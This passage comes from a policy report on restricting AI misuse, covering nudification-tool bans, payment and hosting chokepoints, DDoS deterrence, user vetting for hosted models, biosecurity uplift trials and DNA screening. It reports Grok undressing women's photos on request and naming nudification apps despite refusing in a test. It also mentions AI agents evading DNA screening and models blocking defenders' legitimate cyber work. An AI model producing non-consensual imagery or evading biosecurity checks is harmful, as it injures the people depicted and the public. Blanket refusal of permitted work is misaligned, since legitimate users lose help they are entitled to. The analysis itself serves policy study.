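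These counts depend on where analysts look and how openly offenders share images. They also include images that offenders made on their own computers with adapted models, which a ban on commercial tools would hardly affect. The last row of the table more closely reflects the harm that nudification tools do. It comes from Report Remove, a service that British children can use to request the removal of sexual images of themselves. Analysts confirmed illegal images in 268 of the 420 reports in early 2026, already more than the 221 confirmed in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect children's growing awareness of the service.

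### Whom the laws bind

| Law | Whom it binds | Penalties include |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2026 | Providers of the tools, and deployers who use them to make such images | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK offences, 2025 and 2026 | Anyone who makes or supplies a tool, creates an image or asks for one; platforms | Up to five years in prison for developing a model to make CSAM |
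| South Korea's 2024 amendments | Anyone who makes, shares, possesses, buys or views an image | Up to seven years for making one; up to three years or 30 million won (about $22,000) for possessing, buying or viewing |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Anyone who publishes an image; platforms | Up to two years for publishing, or three if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms |

**The European Union.** The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) added the ban to the AI Act in July and gave companies until 2 December to comply. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody may sell a system made to produce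 such content, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against it (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Deployers may not use any system to make such content.

The requirement for safety measures extends the ban from obvious nudification sites to general-purpose image generators. The law's preamble mentions filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and software that checks requests and finished images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. It is not yet clear how much of this a company must do. The European Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban therefore started to apply before the guidance was final. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that lawmakers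 added the new prohibitions "in a very rushed way" and that the Commission had not provided a robust impact assessment.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A €35 million fine is about what Indicator estimated the entire industry earned in a year, so it would ruin almost any operator who had to pay it. But collecting it from a company in Belize could be as hard as collecting the Dutch fine from Clearview.

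Someone who uses a tool for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the AI Act, so a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't break the Act, though he may break his country's criminal law. Under a separate directive, EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to share such images.

In Britain, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, adds offences for those who make or supply the tools. The Home Office issued instructions to the police in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone flags it. Separate offences cover AI models for making CSAM, and developing one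 carries a prison sentence of up to five years, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

**South Korea.** In September 2024, weeks after the public learned of Telegram groups in which boys and men swapped fake nudes of classmates, teachers and relatives, the National Assembly extended the law to people who neither make nor share such images. This is the purest demand-side control of the four. American courts have left less room for such offences when an image shows no real child. Korean police arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, 548 of them teenagers. The arrests show that police can find many users, probably because victims and offenders often know each other, but not whether the threat of prison deters teenagers.

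In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce this duty since May 2026. The Act does not cover toolmakers or people who make an image but don't share it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the short deadline will push platforms to delete lawful images without checking the request.

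### Gaps in enforcement

Some foreign sites already ignore British rules on age checks, and their operators may ignore a ban as well. Since July 2025, pornographic sites open to British visitors have had to verify that users are adults. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 nudification sites were accessible from Britain, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found real age checks on two of them. Another 61 had a button for visitors to click to say they were 18, and the remaining 100 had no age check.

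The Institute also criticises Britain's Online Safety Act for not requiring app stores to assess the risk of illegal content, though social networks and search engines must do so. It is unclear whether the regulator, Ofcom, could use the Act to cut off payment companies that deal in cryptocurrency.

Shultz and colleagues make similar complaints about EU law. Its strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, but most of the images are on small sites, often outside Europe. The law sets no fixed deadline for removing the images, and victims have to find and report them themselves. The researchers want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want search engines to drop every result from a website once the authorities have seized it, since results for 26 of the politicians still pointed to sites that no longer existed.

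### App stores, advertisers and web hosts

A nudification site in the Seychelles still needs services from well-known companies. Lakatos reviewed 85 sites in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages and protects sites from attack. Visitors could sign in to 53 of the 85 with a Google account. In the Institute's larger sample of 181 sites, 104 used Cloudflare and 65 had bought their web addresses from one registrar, Namecheap. The Institute does not suggest that the companies knew.

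This bottleneck is weaker than the one that makes chips easier to control. Chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's machines, whereas a website that loses Cloudflare can switch to a competitor, and the software these sites use makes switching quick. The Institute therefore thinks that providers would have to act together.

Hosts can sometimes do lasting damage by cutting off a site, though. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025. Its operators said it closed because a service provider had dropped them and they had lost their data. A library of videos built up over years is much harder to replace than a tool that anyone can set up from a published model.

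Advertising is a less important route than the number of advertisements suggests. The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Typed the address or used a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

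Removing every advertisement and social media link would at first have reduced visits to these sites by about 6%. The eventual loss would probably be larger, because people who now type in the address must have heard of the site somewhere. Search engines are a better target. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned nudification tools, or articles recommending them, on the first page of results. They could remove these results or show warnings above them. Such warnings have modestly reduced repeat searches for CSAM.

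Six chatbots, including Grok, which is built into the social network X, refused to list nudification apps when the Institute asked. But Patane saw Grok name and link to such services when X users publicly asked it which app had made a picture. A refusal in a single test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot won't direct people to these apps.

### How spammers lost their banks

Computer scientists have studied a similar trade, the sale of counterfeit pills, watches and software through junk email. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy, which led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails. Sending email cost so little that spammers could tolerate this response rate, and when a filter blocked nine tenths of their email, they sent more.

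*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed links from nearly a billion spam messages and traced the payments from more than 100 test purchases, looking for something that sellers who advertised through spam could not replace cheaply. Web addresses and hosting were cheap and plentiful, but just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. A seller who lost his bank needed days or weeks to find another that would accept card payments.

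Brand owners then tried to stop sellers from taking card payments. They bought counterfeit goods, identified the seller's bank from the card payment and complained to Visa or Mastercard, whose rules forbid illegal sales. The bank usually closed the seller's account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that persistent complaints badly disrupted the sellers, though a few isolated ones did little.

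The operators of nudification sites seem to have learned from this. Square's name appears on 39 of the 181 sites and PayPal's on 20, but a logo does not prove that the company processes payments there. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced payments on 28 of the busier sites and found that "pay by card" buttons led to intermediaries that turn the money into cryptocurrency, so the card company may never see what the customer bought. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's payment systems.

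One site with over a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruits "dealers" to collect money through their personal accounts on Venmo, Cash App and similar services, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. A business that could keep an ordinary card account would have little reason to do this. The arrangement suggests that pressure on payments is already reducing what the site earns, since the dealers want a share and some customers will give up before they finish paying.

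Repeating the old campaign against these tools would be harder. Companies that fought counterfeiters, such as software and drug makers, could afford test purchases month after month, but a teenage victim cannot. Test purchases are also more awkward. The Institute's researchers refused to pay the operators or generate any images, for ethical and legal reasons. A payment company or police force could partly avoid this problem by buying credits and leaving them unspent.

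Cutting off payments would not directly stop someone who wants only one image, because the first few are free. But the operators use customers' payments to cover their computing costs, and without that money they would have little reason to give images away.

### What takedowns have achieved so far

Platforms removed apps, advertisements and accounts throughout 2025, yet the ten leading sites tracked by Indicator received more than 10 million visits that October, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the ten, received 1.98 million visits, over twice its monthly average for the six months to May. The removals did not shrink the market, though traffic might have grown faster without them.

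Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable. Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 services in 2023, and the Institute counted 40.1 million to 181 sites in 2026. The later survey covered five times as many sites, so part of the apparent growth may come from counting more sites.

Patane describes how sellers keep advertising these tools. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram replaced "undress" with words such as "spicy" and covered women's bodies with emojis or black boxes. One group of 20 Facebook pages advertised ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical sites. Some contained code intended to show automated checkers a harmless page. Promoters also planted documents on the websites of universities and American state agencies, because search engines tend to rank pages at those addresses higher. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements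 for such tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, even though Meta prohibits them.

A seller can waste effort too. In eleven months, about 45,000 accounts on X, most of them probably automated, posted 74,000 messages promoting one service, but the posts Patane checked had attracted almost no response.

App stores have had more success. In March 2026 the Institute easily found nudification apps on both Google Play and Apple's App Store. In June the same searches found none, and Indicator reported that Google and Apple had removed 43 apps it had flagged. The two companies control nearly all app downloads, and most people don't know how to install an app any other way. Ordinary photo editors that can also undress people may still be in the stores, since a search for "nudify" does not find them, and YouTube videos explain how to install modified apps from elsewhere.

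Telegram seems to be at the other extreme. It removes nudification bots when journalists report them, but the bots' descriptions often link to a backup, so customers know in advance where to go.

Grok is the clearest case of a supplier restricting its own product. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women. xAI, the company behind Grok, limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The Institute counted 428,000 posts between November and the end of March in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. Users still made about 33,000 such posts in February and 15,000 in March, though Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

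Demand on X fell steeply once the free, instant supply ended, though some of the fall would have happened anyway as news coverage faded. No one knows how many users gave up and how many went to a nudification site, but some asked Grok to recommend another app, so they were evidently still looking.

### Figures that would show success

There are no data yet on the effect of the EU ban, and the British offences for toolmakers are not much older. Later data can be compared with several measurements from before the bans. For example, British visitors could open 163 sites on 1 April 2026, and the ten busiest sites received 3.1 million visits from Britain over three months.

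Total traffic will be a poor guide to the ban's effect unless researchers also track similar countries without a ban, as Umbach and colleagues did with countries where Google showed no warning. Researchers would have to include replacement websites, or a site that changed its name would look like a success. They would also have to allow for Europeans who use a virtual private network to appear to be elsewhere.

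A second test is whether enforcement hurts operators financially. It probably does if they lose the intermediaries that handle their card payments, raise their prices or stop offering free images. The number of closed websites is much weaker evidence, because one owner may have a dozen. Fines and convictions would show that the authorities can penalize some offenders, but not that fewer people are making these images.

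The most important figures concern victims. If Thorn repeated its survey with the same questions, a fall from 6% to 3% would be better evidence than any change in traffic. Reports from British children, now 70 a month, should eventually fall too, but they could rise at first if the new laws encourage more children to come forward.

The bans will probably reduce casual use the most. A teenager who relies on an app store, a search engine and a bank card may not care enough to get around restrictions on all three. People who run an adapted model on their own computers don't need these services, and nobody can recall the models they have downloaded. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made images could therefore keep rising even if far fewer schoolgirls become victims.

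## Malicious users of general-purpose models

A government can ban nudification tools outright because they have almost no legitimate use, but it cannot sensibly ban ChatGPT because some fraudsters use it. The developer of a closed model can instead choose its customers by checking who they are, reading their requests and refusing to serve anyone who misuses the model.

### Checks on people who use hosted models

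A company can start controlling access when someone opens an account. It can ask for a phone number or payment card, or for an identity document if the person wants a riskier service. It can also refuse users in whole countries, as OpenAI does with Russia.

Software called a classifier checks requests and answers for signs of misuse and blocks some of them. Companies also look for patterns of misuse over time and across accounts. Investigators can read a suspicious customer's conversations and close the account.

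In cybersecurity, defenders and criminals often ask for the same help. The models that Anthropic offers to the general public therefore block most cyber work, including work by defenders, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Developers now try to solve this problem by vetting security professionals. Anthropic's programme has had three levels of access since October 2026, and approved customers face fewer blocks. OpenAI announced in April that it would extend a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

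Vetting users is attractive because it could stop most attackers while still helping most defenders. Suppose 990 defenders and ten attackers want the same help. If the company refuses everyone, it stops all ten attackers but also turns away all 990 defenders. If it vets them and approves 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, it stops nine attackers and turns away only 99 defenders. These approval rates are invented, and a skilled attacker might pass more often.

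An attacker could also steal the account of someone who has passed vetting. Since June 2026, OpenAI has therefore required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security. Vetted users get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious software or test a fix, but the safeguards still block requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems.

Biology has a smaller version of the same arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI opened a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners who work on defences against disease, as OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains.

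For a time in June 2026, the US government did some of the vetting itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken two models offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Officials then let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use one of them, Mythos 5. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A government that picks the customers can keep out hostile states but can also favour businesses it likes.

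### Influence campaigns and scams

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The organisation hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

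The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the messages to editors, and write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

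AI seems to have saved both groups time without changing their methods much. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Closing the accounts therefore slows such a group down but leaves its front organisation, staff and published articles in place.

The bans had another benefit. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that these updates helped expose campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If ChatGPT had refused the first suspicious request, investigators would have learned much less. A company may sometimes do more good by watching an account for a while before closing it, although the user can do more harm in the meantime.

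Scammers also use AI mostly to speed up work they already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and used an automated chatbot for some of their conversations with targets.

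These cases don't show how much fraud the bans prevented. A developer can count the accounts it closes, but it doesn't know how many scammers it missed and usually cannot tell how much money victims lost or what the banned users did next.

### The cost of losing an account

A banned user loses the account and anything saved in it. To return, he may need a new email address, phone number and payment card, and perhaps a virtual private network to hide his location. The Russian and Iranian operators were already using such networks.

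Some banned users come back, and a ban by one company is only an inconvenience to groups that also use other companies' models. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it banned another set of accounts from the same operation. By then the group was also making videos with other companies' AI tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

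How much a ban hurts depends on how soon it comes and how hard the account is to replace. Suppose a scammer earns $300 a day with the help of an account that costs him $50 in fees and time to replace:

| Days until the ban | Cost of a new account | Earned per account | Share lost to replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 | $6,000 | 0.8% |
| 20 | $600 | $6,000 | 10% |
| 2 | $50 | $600 | 8% |
| 2 | $600 | $600 | 100% |

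In this example, a strict identity check and quick detection together wipe out the scammer's profit, though neither does much alone. They would be less effective against a government agency, which doesn't need to make money. They would also achieve little if the scammer could switch to another provider with weaker checks.

A ban is more serious for a vetted professional. A security researcher who loses access to a permissive model can't get it back with a new email address, and her employer may lose access too.

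### Police advertisements for would-be attackers

Low-level cybercrime offers better evidence on deterrence because researchers can count the attacks. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers flood a server or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell these attacks to people with no technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game or disrupt a school exam. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

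Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The advertisements warned that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) compared attacks on British and American targets, with both indexed to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, so growth stopped, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

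This was an impressive result for a campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues called the reduction "clear and lasting". But *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a later study involving several of the same researchers, reports that the effect vanished shortly after the advertisements stopped.

Police forces elsewhere in Europe copied the idea, with less success. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They compared changes in attacks on these countries with changes in similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 29.6% during one of the two Dutch campaigns.

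The difference has several possible reasons. During the British campaign, officers also visited young people at home to warn them and invited some to workshops. A visit shows a teenager that the police can find him, which an advertisement cannot do. The European advertisements also relied less on legal threats, and some appealed to players' sense of fairness instead. Finally, attacks on Dutch websites may come from countries where nobody saw the advertisements. On one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands.

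The seven later campaigns are a reason to doubt that advertisements alone caused the British result. Still, advertisements are so cheap that even a small effect could justify them, provided that the police keep paying for them. An AI company can show warnings inside its own service indefinitely at almost no cost.

### Seizing the attack-for-hire sites

Police have also tried to remove the supply, mainly by taking over booters' web addresses so that customers find a police notice instead of the site.

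| Action | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Minimal | – |

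The first three estimates come from Collier and colleagues and the last two from Vu and colleagues. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used internet traffic data to study the December 2018 seizures and also found only a temporary reduction. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled in reprisal after the Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser.

Booters recover quickly because an operator needs little more than a new web address. Over half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, after a median of one day. Customers were slower to follow, and the replacement sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. But the volume of attacks recovered, probably because many customers went to competitors.

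NightmareStresser shows how long a booter can last. American authorities seized a web address connected to it in 2022. They seized the service again in September 2026, by which time it had reportedly gathered more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

The seizures may have damaged trust more than supply. British police set up fake booters before the December 2022 operation, waited for customers to register and then warned them. Vu and colleagues found that people on hacking forums began to see the market as less safe, and some operators left it.

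Small obstacles also put off many buyers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of PayPal customers at vDOS, a large booter service, switched to Bitcoin. The remaining customers probably kept the service profitable until police arrested the men behind it.

Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that by September 2026 police action seemed to have reduced the number of attacks, but the remaining ones were more powerful. Attackers controlled larger networks of hijacked machines, including cloud servers. If casual customers give up while serious attackers improve their methods, the damage can grow even as the number of attacks falls.

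### Why deterrence fails for rare catastrophes

Deterring casual offenders does a lot of good when each offence causes about the same harm. Suppose 90 casual users each make one fake image and ten determined users each make five. Deterring every casual user prevents 90 of the 140 images, or 64%.

The arithmetic changes if a single success is a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people want to build a biological weapon. Ninety are casual seekers with a 0.01% chance of success each, and ten are determined, with a 5% chance each. These numbers are invented. If one person's success doesn't depend on anyone else's, then:

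Chance that everyone fails = 0.9999^90 × 0.95^10 ≈ 59.3%

Chance that at least one succeeds = 100% − 59.3% = 40.7%

If warnings and the threat of prison deter every casual seeker, the ten determined people remain, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40.1%. Deterring nine tenths of the people therefore lowers the risk by about half a percentage point.

The next table changes one number at a time:

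| Assumption | Nobody deterred | All casual seekers deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| Casual seekers' chance rises to 1% | 75.8% | 40.1% |
| Determined seekers' chance falls to 1% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Deterrence becomes much more valuable if AI gives amateurs a real chance of building the weapon, but it still does not reduce the risk from determined people. Making the weapon harder to build lowers that risk directly, which supports Anderljung and Hazell's view that especially severe harm can justify limits on a capability. Police can also lower the risk without relying on deterrence, by finding determined people before they succeed.

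### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have begun to test how much AI helps amateurs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, which could have hidden what the models were able to do.

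Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

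An increase of that size for amateurs would hardly change the total risk in the invented example. If AI made each casual seeker 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would rise from 40.7% to 40.9%. If it did the same for the ten determined people, raising each one's chance from 5% to 7%, the total would be 52.2%. The trial recruited only novices, so it cannot show how much AI helps people who already have some training.

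The models in the trial are also more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes two newer findings that are more worrying. In one study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In another test, AI agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments. The review suggests that AI may currently help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, hands-on skill remains an obstacle, though nobody knows for how long.

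### Developers' risk thresholds

Some developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with known weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company treats that model as having reached it. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

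Another approach is to ask whether a new model adds to an existing danger. The AI company Reflection tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its Beam model than with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Experimenters scored the plans on 14 points, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

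That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and only one virus was covered, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The comparison with an existing model is also weak, because if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, each release can pass while the total danger keeps rising.

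### Screening orders for DNA

Anyone who designs a virus with AI still has to make it. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist firms, which gives those firms a chance to stop a dangerous order. A firm that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. It can also verify the customer's identity and check whether the order comes from a real laboratory with a good reason to want the material.

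This is a supply-side control on a physical input, like the controls on chemicals used to make drugs. Its advantage over checks by AI companies is that it applies whichever model the customer used, and even if the customer used none. It can also stop determined people. If screening halved everyone's chance of success in the invented example, the total risk would fall from 40.7% to 22.7%, a far larger reduction than would come from deterring all 90 casual seekers.

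The drug cases suggest that a customer whom one firm refuses may look for another that asks fewer questions, so voluntary screening by the best firms leaves a gap. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would narrow that gap, but only if other countries imposed one too. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the makers of those machines need rules too.

AI may also make DNA screening harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading it in tests. Firms that rely on a fixed list of dangerous sequences will therefore have to keep improving their methods. Checking customers as well as sequences helps because someone who disguises a dangerous order must still pass as a legitimate customer.

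### When anyone can download the model

Most of the controls on hosted models disappear once a developer publishes the weights. The developer cannot recall the copies or close the accounts of people who run the model at home, and users can remove the safeguards with modest skill and money. Vetting users also loses most of its purpose, since an attacker who fails the checks can download a similar model that doesn't require them.

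Some users can still be traced after a model is published. Many people pay a company to run an open model for them because they lack the hardware, and that company can check identities and ban accounts. But many companies may sell access to the same model, so a banned customer can switch to another company.

The protection provided by controls on closed models therefore depends on how soon open models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and an average over many tests may not apply to a particular dangerous ability.

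A three-month delay can help some kinds of defence. Anthropic gave organisations that protect critical software early access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. Software companies can often repair a flaw in days or weeks. Developing a vaccine or rebuilding a hospital's defences takes longer, so the same delay helps less in biology.

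A developer has more choices before it publishes a model. It can host the model first and publish it only after a period of testing. It can also have testers remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, since criminals will be able to use that version. If the model proves too dangerous, the developer can keep it closed or publish a weaker one.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse questions it may still be able to answer, whereas filtering tries to keep it from learning the answers. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data for several small models. The filtered models were much more resistant than models with conventional safeguards to later attempts to teach them the missing material,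 and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A determined person could therefore get around the filter, but would first have to find the right documents. The experiment also used models far smaller than today's best, which may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It would do little about fraud or propaganda, since a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a dishonest one.

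## Lawful buyers such as employers, schools and armed forces

Many of the organisations whose use of AI worries lawmakers are easy to find. A bank that misuses AI cannot return under a false name, and neither can an employer whose software unfairly rejects applicants or a police force that arrests the wrong person because of a false match.

Demand-side control should therefore be easiest with these buyers. An organisation that keeps records and stays in one place ought to run a high risk of being caught if it breaks the rules, and it knows its own use of AI better than the developer does. Curl and Rozenshtein add that governments often need no new law, because the agencies that already supervise hiring, medical devices and road safety can apply their existing powers to AI. They also warn that such agencies can grow too close to the industries they supervise.

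So far the results are much worse than this argument suggests.

### Duties on deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for organisations that use AI. Its "high-risk" uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Organisations using high-risk systems must supervise them, follow the provider's instructions and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge credit or price life and health insurance, must assess the effects on people's rights before using a high-risk system.

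None of these duties applies yet, so there is no compliance record to examine. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this summer's amendments to the Act moved the start date for uses like these from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Under the Act, a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk because it doesn't materially influence any decision. But a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, which should include most software that ranks job applicants. The employer using the software has no say in this classification, whereas a similar law in New York City leaves it almost entirely to the employer to decide whether the software is covered.

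### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also post the results online and tell applicants that they use the tools.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the "impact ratio" is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76. American employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

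About five months after the law took effect, 155 students posed as job seekers and looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit report they could find, a total of 44 by November 2024. They had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

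The missing audits do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool at all, and others may have sent their notices by email. An employer that uses a tool can also decide that the law doesn't cover it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and an interview needs an audit. If it cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two factors to 35% each, it no longer needs one, even though the software is the same and may be just as biased.

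Nobody outside the company can check those weights, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The city relied on complaints from applicants to start investigations, but applicants usually can't tell whether a tool has scored them. The paper's researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

Employers also have good reasons not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a full year. If the city caught one offender in 100 and imposed the maximum for a year, the expected fine would be $5,475. But a published audit showing bias could help rejected applicants sue. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a company's lawyers may see breaking the law as the smaller risk. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The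 tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

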